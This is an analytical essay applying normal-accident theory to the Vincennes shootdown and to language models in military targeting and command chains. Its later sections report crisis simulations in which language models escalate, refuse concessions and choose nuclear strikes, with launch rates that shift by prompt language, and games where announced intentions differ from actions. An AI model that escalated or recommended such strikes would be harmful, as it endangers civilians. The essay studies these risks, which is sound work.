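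After the hearings, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment." A person under stress who is already convinced of a story may unconsciously misread evidence to fit it. The petty officer was certain he was watching an F-14 attack. He repeated his warnings whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly shouting by the end. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, accepted scenario fulfillment as the most reasonable explanation, since the petty officer's own console should have shown a steady climb. The explanation fits the petty officer's behavior, but it would fit almost any false report from a frightened man, and it does not predict which wrong numbers he would give.

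Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the petty officer confused altitude with distance, or that listeners took his distances for altitudes. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" could have meant either. Crist noted that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly what someone would get by reading each mile of distance as a thousand feet of altitude. The petty officer also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. These matches may be coincidence, but they are better evidence of what went wrong than his state of mind is.

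### Track number 4474

A third explanation involves the track number that Aegis gives each aircraft it follows, which the crew uses when asking about that aircraft. Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, numbered it 4131. The ships shared tracks through a radio data network called Link 11. At 06:48 Vincennes's computers matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester joined the network and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

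Cox states as fact that Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was true, but it described a US Navy jet descending to its aircraft carrier. Ding's *Machine Failing* treats this account as possible. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not mention the exchange when he reviewed Fogarty's report. He called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of the day and wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile it with the data.

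Fogarty's own timeline gives the account some support. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes called up track number 4474 for five seconds. The number then belonged to the distant jet, which was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered Flight 655 approaching at 445 or 450 knots, but the tapes show it at no more than about 385. The range-and-altitude explanation cannot account for the speeds they remembered.

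Fogarty concluded that tracks were not mixed up on Link 11, because track number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out Cox's version, in which track number 4474 passed from one aircraft to another and someone kept using it for the first aircraft.

The timing fits the account less well. The system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, probably before the false reports began at 06:53:45. Anyone who read a full display would also have seen the aircraft was 110 miles away. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their own displays, so nobody can establish whether one of them asked for 4474.

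In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), Dotterway, an Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, statistically compared the speeds, altitudes and distances on the tapes with those that witnesses recalled. She also interviewed Rogers, and concluded that the pattern supported his argument that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. She saw the main problem as a lack of negative feedback, meaning information that would have corrected the mistake, and considered stress less important than Fogarty had. Her results deserve some weight, but she worked from the unclassified record, and recollections from after the event are a weak basis for choosing between the explanations.

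The reports of descent could well have had more than one cause. One operator could have read out the wrong track while another confused range with altitude, and a crew that expected an attack would have been less likely to question either error. The false Mode II reply has a fairly secure explanation, but the reports of descent do not, even though almost everything the radar detected was recorded.

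### What USS Sides saw

Sides was tracking the same aircraft with its own radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, heard over the radio that the aircraft had been labeled an F-14. According to Cox, Carlson had the aircraft warned, then pointed a missile-guidance radar at it and saw no reaction. It gave off none of the signals he would expect from an F-14 and was climbing steadily. Carlson judged it to be an airliner but did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than he had on Sides.

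The U.S. Department of Defense investigation describes Carlson's judgment more narrowly: he concluded that the aircraft was no threat. His reasons were how far from Sides it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and precedent. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his sailors said they had identified the aircraft as a regular "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for this airline service, and had told the officer running the control room, who did not remember hearing it. Another sailor described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

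Sides could have supplied the correction that Dotterway found missing. The ship had a separate radar and was not fighting gunboats, and its crew had judged the aircraft correctly. But it had been ordered under Rogers's tactical control a few minutes earlier. Carlson's silence is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although he had not seen the output and deferred to what he supposed Vincennes's better system was showing.

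On Vincennes the problem was almost the reverse. The combat system had the right altitude, but Rogers acted on what his crew told him. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

### Crew error, training and design

The case for crew error in the last half-minute is strong. Rogers's air-defense adviser had a console in front of him that showed the aircraft's altitude, but he passed on the reports of descent without checking it. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them." Crist thought the last report may have been decisive. Crowe disagreed, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and many other uncertainties remained. Letters bound with the U.S. Department of Defense report show that Crist had also given one officer an administrative censure, which Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered him to withdraw.

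Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved much of the responsibility for air defense from the officer who normally coordinated it to the adviser, and had assigned the adviser to speak to headquarters on the radio. The officer left in the coordinator's seat was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. In the final minute or so he pressed the "engage" button four times, and each time the console prompted him to select a weapon. Crist concluded that these changes in responsibility had removed a second check on the information reaching Rogers.

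It is less clear that the ship was badly trained in general. It held the highest readiness ratings, and Fogarty found its training adequate. But its crew had never been in combat, and because it left in a hurry, it had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. One exercise in the Philippines required the crew to pick out attackers among other air traffic, but they relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted reply that identifies friendly military aircraft and was little help in telling an enemy fighter from an airliner. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some incoming aircraft behaved like airliners.

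Experience in the Gulf would have pushed the crew in the same direction. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic center in a single week that July. Most airliners never drew a ship's attention as possible threats, so an operator could easily come to assume that any aircraft he challenged was military.

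Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how armed forces buy software, as he does for the Patriot failure at Dhahran. His software development lifecycle theory concerns the usual "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the program, and operators try it only near the end. Ding argues that this leaves operators with confusing displays, and that by the time someone notices a problem, a redesign costs too much. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage. He also applies the theory to the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

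In the Vincennes case, Ding points to the lack of a rate-of-climb display and to the Navy's single, short review of the specification. Fogarty's findings support the point about displays. An operator's console gave the altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so he had to compare it with the previous one from memory. The large screens that Rogers used could not show current altitude. Fogarty recommended an altitude option for the screens and a range gate that followed the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" added. Fogarty also noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, where few airliners fly low between warships and an enemy coast.

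These are persuasive signs of poor design, but they do not show that consulting operators earlier would have fixed it. Ding accepts that operators cannot anticipate every situation in which they will use a system, and few of those the Navy might have consulted would have imagined a gunfight beneath an air route. The ship had also used the same displays during its previous weeks in the Gulf without shooting anything down. The design made the mistakes easier to make and harder to catch, while the gunfight and the crew's expectations help explain why those mistakes happened together on July 3.

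### Was it a system accident?

Some people had foreseen the general danger. On June 8 the frigate USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another airliner, and Dubai's air traffic controllers protested. Ships first received airline schedules from the regional command on June 28, five days before the shootdown. The inquiry's exhibits include a June 1988 message about how well Aegis ships exchanged tracks over the network. But the record contains no sign that anyone had predicted that a military reply from a parked aircraft might be linked to a late airliner, let alone that this might coincide with a reused track number.

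The crew could see some of what was going wrong. Several consoles showed the true altitude, and one petty officer remembered that the track number had changed. The false Mode II reply was much harder to detect because it appeared to come from the selected aircraft. Aegis had no matching reply in its records, but few people under fire would have thought to check them.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That was too little time to send a fighter to look at the aircraft or to retune the radio and call air traffic control. Checking the altitude would have taken a few seconds, and there were 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of descent and the decision to fire. Rogers had also gained some time by waiting when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but nobody used it to recheck the identification.

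Sides was an independent source of information. Rogers could have asked its captain, Carlson, what he saw, or Carlson could have volunteered it. Waiting longer was a less attractive option, given what Rogers believed about missile ranges.

On these answers, the misidentification comes close to Perrow's idea of a system accident. A hand-operated range gate, unusual weather and a late flight were each minor, but together they led the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter. The failure to check the altitude was a more ordinary lapse, which an attentive officer or a better display could have prevented. The gunfight contributed to both errors by taking up Rogers's attention and making an air attack seem likely. According to Cox, the ship was in the gunfight partly because Rogers had chosen to go there.

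USS Sides offers a rough comparison. Its crew tracked the same aircraft, heard the same label for it, and also got no answer to their warning. But they were not in a gunfight, they did not report a Mode II reply, and the aircraft was going to pass them at a distance, while it flew almost straight at Vincennes. With so many differences, it is impossible to say which one kept them from making the same mistake.

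Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was a matter for human judgment. Both statements are fair, and they set the baseline for judging general-purpose models. The shootdown killed 290 people even though the crew had accurate software with a narrow job. That narrow job made the error easier to trace. Since Aegis did not identify the aircraft, the wrong label could only have come from the crew, and investigators could use the tapes to separate most of what the system had recorded from what the crew believed.

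## Whether a general-purpose model adds interactive complexity

A language model in the control room of the Vincennes could have named the type of the approaching aircraft, which Aegis could not do. An officer could have given it the radar track, the stray military reply and the list of commercial flights, and asked what was approaching. The model might have matched the late take-off to the right flight, which the crew failed to do, or it might have wrongly identified the aircraft as an F-14 and given a convincing explanation.

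The argument that such a model makes system accidents more likely has five steps:

1. System accidents come from interactions between parts that nobody foresaw.
2. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input.
3. Nobody has a full specification of what it should do with each input.
4. When it goes wrong, its errors read as fluently as its correct answers.
5. It therefore adds more unforeseen interactions to a decision chain than purpose-built software does.

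Each of the first four statements is at least partly true. The fifth is harder to establish because it compares two kinds of component and its truth depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the rest of the chain.

### Complicated parts and complex interactions

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, call AI systems highly complex and cite the 175 billion parameters, or weights, of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The parameter count shows that the model is a complicated component, but Perrow's interactive complexity concerns how the parts of a whole system affect one another. A laptop's processor has billions of transistors, yet it reliably carries out a spreadsheet's calculations. A language model that only summarizes weather reports for one clerk can have as many parameters as one that helps choose targets,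 but its interactions with the rest of the system are close to linear.

Size matters indirectly, through opacity. A component is opaque to people who cannot work out by inspecting it why it produced a particular output or what it will do with a new input. Almost all software is opaque to its users. The sailors on Vincennes could not see why a military reply seemed to come from the airliner, but engineers who knew how the range gate worked could explain it afterwards. Even the developer of a language model usually cannot explain its outputs in that way.

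The model's opacity accounts for two of Perrow's eight marks of interactive complexity: indirect information and limited understanding. A third, one part serving several purposes, appears when staff use the same model to rank targets, draft the legal memo and write the commander's brief. The other five, such as feedback loops and poor separation between subsystems, depend on how engineers connect the model to the rest of the system.

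Bianchi and colleagues make a better argument than the one based on parameter count. Early translation programs worked in stages, such as labeling each word's part of speech, translating the words, and then adding the right endings. Developers checked each stage and could stop an error before it reached the next. A single neural network now does the whole job and produces no intermediate results for developers to check. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large general-purpose model as a single component may seem to reduce interactions, although the model has absorbed many components, inputs and human choices.

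Replacing several programs with one model can make a chain more complex by Perrow's definition, which depends on what operators can see and understand, even though the chain has fewer visible links. Five programs in a row have four handovers, and a person or a test can look at each of them. If one model replaces all five, those handovers disappear. The Pentagon's AI chief presented a similar consolidation as an achievement when he said that Maven had replaced up to ten systems.

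### Hazards that people already knew about

The first step of the argument is true by definition, because Perrow defines a system accident as an unforeseen interaction. How many disasters fit that definition is an open question. Kroll and colleagues call it a common misconception that Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. In their view, people knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting.

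They cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the incidents. They also cite the 737 MAX, for which Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in one of its military tankers was evidence enough. The version in the airliner differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

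If neglect causes most disasters, a component that adds unforeseen interactions worsens a less common cause. Buyers of language models also know that the models sometimes state falsehoods, so an investigator could hardly call a false sentence in a target brief unforeseeable. The way it combined with an outdated photograph and a rushed legal review might still have been unforeseeable.

The Boeing case is still directly relevant to general-purpose models because it shows the danger of treating a good record in one job as evidence of fitness for another. A military may choose a model for targeting work partly because it has summarized thousands of diplomatic cables well, but that record is little evidence of how it will judge a blurred image of a truck.

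### Open inputs and missing specifications

Unlike an aircraft tracker, a language model lets a staff officer paste in a rumor. It also accepts photographs, manual pages and other programs' summaries, and will produce an answer from any mixture of them. Engineers can restrict these inputs by giving users a fixed form or by limiting the documents the model sees. The restrictions remove some of the flexibility that made the model attractive, which gives a commander in a hurry a reason to ask for them to be lifted.

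The lack of a specification makes testing harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method currently exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Bianchi and colleagues describe a related weakness they call incompleteness. Developers often accept a model once its average score passes some threshold, and the researchers ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time. Users also cannot tell from an average which answers are wrong.

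A specification does not guarantee safety either. Kroll and colleagues note that checking a program against its specification covers only the conditions the specification's writers assumed. Aegis met its specification on the day of the shootdown. But the specification did limit the ways Aegis could mislead its crew. It could have given them a wrong altitude, but it could not have generated a false intelligence report or a made-up reason to fire. This is the best argument for the third step, and it holds even though some purpose-built software has bad specifications.

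### Fluent errors

Computer systems made plausible errors before language models existed. NORAD's false warning of June 1980 had exactly the format of a real one. Narrow AI can also make plausible errors. Bianchi and colleagues describe a program that translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", a mistake that got an innocent man into serious trouble. If the program had produced gibberish, somebody would probably have checked the original.

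When a language model makes an error, it can also give an explanation that gives the reader a reason to stop checking. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that an AI system that reports only a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information about it. They compare machine explanations to those in experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The left hemisphere confidently made up reasons for actions that the right hemisphere had started. The comparison is loose, but it supports caution because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Fluency therefore mainly affects whether people notice an error in time, and does not by itself cause the error.

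### Perrow's theory applied to AI

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, written before the current generation of language models, Maas (2018) argued that AI would be prone to normal accidents. Even narrow AI, he wrote, often runs in networked, opaque and tightly coupled systems, in complex or competitive settings. Its errors can spread quickly and are hard to contain or even detect in time. He thought large cascading errors were inevitable, but that the features that produce them could guide safer deployment.

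*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists four features that Maas blamed: complexity together with opacity, the speed of interactions, designers' competing objectives, and races between developers. Opacity affects how well people understand interactions, and speed affects coupling. The other two features describe the organizations that build and buy the technology. The Pentagon's timetable for deploying new models is the kind of pressure Maas had in mind.

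His analysis gives only limited support to the fifth step. It covers narrow AI, including image-recognition programs like those already in Maven, so it does not show that a general-purpose model is worse. It distinguishes both narrow AI and general-purpose models from older software such as Aegis, whose engineers could read the code.

Later writers applied the theory to military settings. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous mainly because a machine built to kill can do far more harm. They do not claim that such weapons fail in new ways. Vuletić (2026) argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that AI couples military functions more tightly and leaves less time for judgment. He imagines an intelligence system that classifies an ambiguous sensor reading as hostile movement. The label appears on dashboards shared by several levels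 of command, and officers treat it as settled before exploring other explanations.

Something very similar happened on the Vincennes without AI, when the F-14 label spread. The mechanism is real, but the example does not show that AI makes it more common. Vuletić describes his findings as untested theoretical propositions.

### How a model could make the chain safer

Purpose-built software can also behave in ways its designers never imagined. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting" in adaptive controllers, programs that adjust their own settings while running a machine. Such a controller could work steadily for a long time, begin to oscillate, and then settle down again. During the steady period, its data varied too little for it to estimate its settings, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied the varied data it needed to correct itself. Designers could not find the problem beforehand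 because it appeared only when the controller ran a real plant. They eventually explained it and can now reduce it, though some remedies bring new problems.

A general-purpose model might also catch errors. On Vincennes the voice reports of a descent contradicted the altitude on several consoles, and the flight list used a different time zone from the crew's. An ordinary alarm could have compared the reported and recorded altitudes if somebody had thought to ask for one. A model that reads everything might detect a contradiction that nobody had thought to check for. The same open-endedness that would make this possible also produces the model's unforeseen errors. The effect on safety depends on whether the model catches errors more often than it makes them, and on whether the crew believes its output when it contradicts their own judgment.

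Flexibility may also loosen the coupling. Perrow counts easily found substitutes as a mark of simpler and more loosely coupled systems. If the program that summarizes drone reports fails, staff can paste the reports into a chatbot and keep working. The logistics command that built its own small applications during the Iran war seems to have gained this kind of freedom. But a substitute helps only if it does not share the fault, and several tools that run on one model may all fail together. The Pentagon also spent months removing Claude, which suggests that a model able to replace many other components may itself be hard to replace.

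The fifth step is therefore most convincing when staff type free text into one model at several stages of the chain, and weak when a model does one job with input from a fixed form and a person checks its output against the source. Nobody appears to have compared the number of unforeseen errors in similar chains with and without such a model. The closest experimental evidence comes from crisis simulations, which show how language models respond to changes that nobody expected to matter.

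### Crisis simulations with language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in simulations of eight imaginary countries: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The simulations started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each ten times. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended the method to measure legal and moral risk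 as well.

Those models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompt wording probably influenced the results. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested that possibility in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ten runs for each change. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1.0 to 0.01, average escalation scores fell by 48 percent. When they instead told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate, scores fell by 57 percent and nuclear actions disappeared. A short summary of research on escalation lowered scores by only 8 percent.

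Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their results show that users can reduce escalation with little effort, at least in this model, which they chose because they expected it to be hard to control. But each of their additions was fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can halve the escalation score when a careful researcher picks them, a hurried officer's wording might raise it. The study also measured only escalation, not whether the imaginary countries achieved their goals.

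Translating a prompt can change whether a model launches a nuclear strike, an effect that nobody designed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country that could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. The prompt told them to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent translated it into Japanese, French and Portuguese and ran each model 30 times in each condition. In a scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of the English runs, 13 percent of the Japanese runs, and all of the French and Portuguese runs. The other two Claude models also launched less in Japanese, while five models launched in most runs in every language.

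Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The instruction to reason in English raised launches from 40 to 93 percent, although it said nothing about nuclear weapons. The four combinations gave these launch rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% | 37% |
| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% | 7% |

The model's reasoning in Japanese referred more often to moral duty and human cost. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings shaped those associations, which is plausible but untested, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Whatever the explanation, a team that tested the model only in English would not have learned how it behaved for an ally working in another language.

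Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI, which also develops military decision systems. They varied the country each model advised and some of the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The combined rate averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points. The models often gave different answers to identical questions.

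A model's behavior on one kind of question was a poor predictor of its behavior on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Of all the models, Gemini chose not to escalate most often, but it also chose nuclear use most often. These results support the third step of the argument better than any general remark about opacity, because they show that success on one test is weak evidence of success on a different task.

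*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to studying interaction. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. No model made a concession. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. He appears to count every choice at or above that level of his escalation scale, including some that are only threats, so the figure may overstate how often the models used the weapons.

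GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline and won none of them against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it escalated far more and won six out of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The games also cast some doubt on whether a model will act on the warning signs it notices. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was winning and wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it still forecast only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won.

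Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was a mistake. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a very high level of escalation short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident raised it to all-out nuclear war. A risky choice combined with a random error, much as in Perrow's accounts. But Payne had planned the accidents, so the games show how little margin the model's choice left for an error.

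### From a simulation to a fielded system

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 studies. It almost never chose nuclear use in the test by Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games with deadlines it always reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, and in Touchent's game it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every condition. Some of this variation is reasonable, because Touchent's prompt required victory and ruled out retaliation, and Payne's players faced certain defeat when time ran out. A human player would also behave differently in a board game than in a briefing. But anyone who relied on only one of these studies would have badly misjudged how the model behaves in general.

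The test format also shapes the answers. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and 39 percent of the others. All 14 models' answers that rejected the arms control options proposed conditional cooperation. They also had no human answers for comparison, so their data cannot show whether officers would have been steadier or more cautious. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses similar experiments to explore theories of conflict and explicitly does not claim that the results apply to states.

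None of these simulations tested the work that Claude reportedly did in Maven, such as drafting briefs for a commander. They had a model choose a national policy from a menu, without the documents, software and staff it would work with in a headquarters. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users have set it up, because instructions, documents and tools may change how the underlying model behaves.

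The simulations also mainly measure how one component responds to its input, while Perrow's theory concerns how several components interact. The simulations make the second and third steps of the argument more credible but leave the fifth largely untested. A direct test would give two groups of staff the same targets, with one group using the model and the other using the older software, and compare the errors that nobody predicted.

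## Language models as the link between separate military systems

Perrow traced system accidents to the connections between parts. A language model affects those connections most when it becomes an integration layer, through which otherwise separate systems exchange information or commands. An officer can ask one model to read a drone report, look up the location in an intelligence database and draft a message for the artillery, even if the three systems have no other link. Before language models, engineers would have had to build each connection.

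### Formats, meanings and retyped data

Before a drone unit's program can send targets to an artillery unit's program, engineers have to agree on a format, such as which field holds the latitude and how many digits it has. They also have to agree on meanings, because one program may mark a target "confirmed" when two sensors have detected it, and the other only when an analyst has approved it. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) calls agreement on format syntactic interoperability and agreement on meaning semantic interoperability. The engineers then write an interface, code that converts the messages, and have to check it again whenever either program changes.

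A message in a shared format can still mean different things to its sender and receiver. On the day of the Vincennes shootdown, the ships' data network transmitted track number 4474 correctly, but the number had been reassigned from the airliner to another aircraft.

Armed forces have built only some of the interfaces they could use. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, attributes this to separate requirements in each service, isolated development projects and contractors' proprietary designs. In US operations centers, analysts read data from several systems on several screens and type it into another system by hand, which the military calls "swivel chair" analysis. NATO has had similar trouble for decades, with secure radios that cannot communicate with foreign ones, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic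 tension* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) also reported that officials of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supports the Pentagon's networks, still wanted stricter data standards in 2025 because separate networks were holding back their plans.

### How a model replaces the interface

Marro and Torr describe a language model as a "universal adapter." It reads the descriptions of two formats, infers which fields correspond, and converts the data or writes code to do so. If a program has no interface for other software, an AI agent can click buttons and fill in forms as a person would. On WebArena, a test of such tasks on websites, the best score rose from 8.87 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 percent for people. Marro and Torr expect a handful of prompts to replace weeks of engineering.

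If a language model writes the code that converts messages between two programs once, engineers can review and test that code, which then behaves like purpose-built software. If the model instead converts each message as it arrives, nobody can test every conversion beforehand, and the model has to interpret a word like "confirmed" afresh each time. It will usually produce a plausible translation even when the two programs define the word differently, a mismatch that engineers writing an ordinary interface would have had a chance to notice.

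Marro and Torr welcome the change because it would free people from closed commercial platforms. They also warn that agents often work without clear logs and that people who only monitor a process become worse at stepping in when it fails. Their argument concerns ordinary digital services, where a mistranslated field usually does much less harm than it would in targeting.

### Tool calls and connector standards

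A language model only produces output such as text. Developers let it act on other systems by adding software that turns some of this output into commands. This is called tool calling. A connector standard provides a common way for many models to call many systems. Anthropic introduced a widely known one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguishes the host, which is the application that contains the model, from clients, which are connectors inside the host, and servers, which offer data or functions from outside. Suppose a headquarters has set up one server for its drone reports and another for its artillery program. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a request would go roughly like this:

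1. The client asks each server which tools it offers. Every tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host gives the model these descriptions together with the officer's request.
3. The model chooses a tool, such as a search of drone reports, and writes the inputs, such as a map square and a date.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server checks the inputs, queries its system and returns the result as text, an image or structured data.
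6. The client passes the result to the model, which answers the officer or calls another tool. It might send the coordinates it has just read to the artillery program.

The last step joins the drone reports to the artillery program, although no engineer wrote code to link them.

The specification leaves several safeguards to application developers. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server may change its list of tools over time. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search," and the client's developers must distinguish between them.

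Servers also do not automatically remember earlier calls. A server can issue an identifier, which the model then has to repeat in each later call. The specification's example is a shopping basket number, but in a headquarters it might be a target number. If the model entered another target's valid number, the server might have no reason to reject the call. Cox thinks Rogers made much the same mistake with track number 4474.

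MCP is a general commercial standard, so it illustrates how such links work without showing how Palantir or the Army built theirs.

### Integration programs in the United States and NATO

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to connect US forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace with one another and with allies, under a concept now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). Its original slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter." A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that people now largely see that goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding spending or measuring progress, and that commands were pursuing largely separate projects.

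Some experiments have nevertheless produced large gains in speed. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told GAO that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and its officials thought advanced AI tools might raise that to 5,000. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct. In another experiment, officials joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. Planners had previously worked this out from separate documents and slides.

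The Army's main project is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces separate systems for jobs such as artillery, logistics and airspace management with data shared among all of them. The Army announced in July that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: the applications soldiers use, a common data source for those applications, computing and storage, and the radios and satellite links that move the information. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. It asked for about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026, but GAO found that the Army had no cost estimate for the whole project.

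The Army describes the shared data layer, rather than a language model, as the heart of NGC2, and AI models work with the data in that layer. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that in exercises in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, while the commander decided whether to fire. The Army is designing NGC2 to take in new AI models quickly. Translation between data formats was still unfinished early in 2026, when the Army's testers listed it among the subjects for later trials.

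An early version of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system for the Army had serious security problems. On September 5, 2025, an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carried Reuters' account of the memo and the replies to it. Anduril, which led the prototype, called the findings an outdated snapshot. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities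 in its own platform, and the Army's chief information officer said the memo had helped the service find and reduce the risks.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs its military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). DefenseScoop reported that NATO listed large language models among the system's applications and said it would help combine intelligence and select targets. By August 2025, staff at NATO's training center in Norway were learning to use it in exercises, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025). The director of NATO's Task Force Maven argued that AI pointed at only one system does not give "a whole picture," in remarks published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO officer, was more cautious, telling Janes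 that the alliance was still "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do and needed to be careful about how data went in and came out.

### Sixty-six paths through one model

A set of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 12 systems have 66. If engineers had built and tested interfaces for 15 of those pairs, the other 51 would have no direct link, and a mistake in one system of such a pair could reach the other only through a person or a third system.

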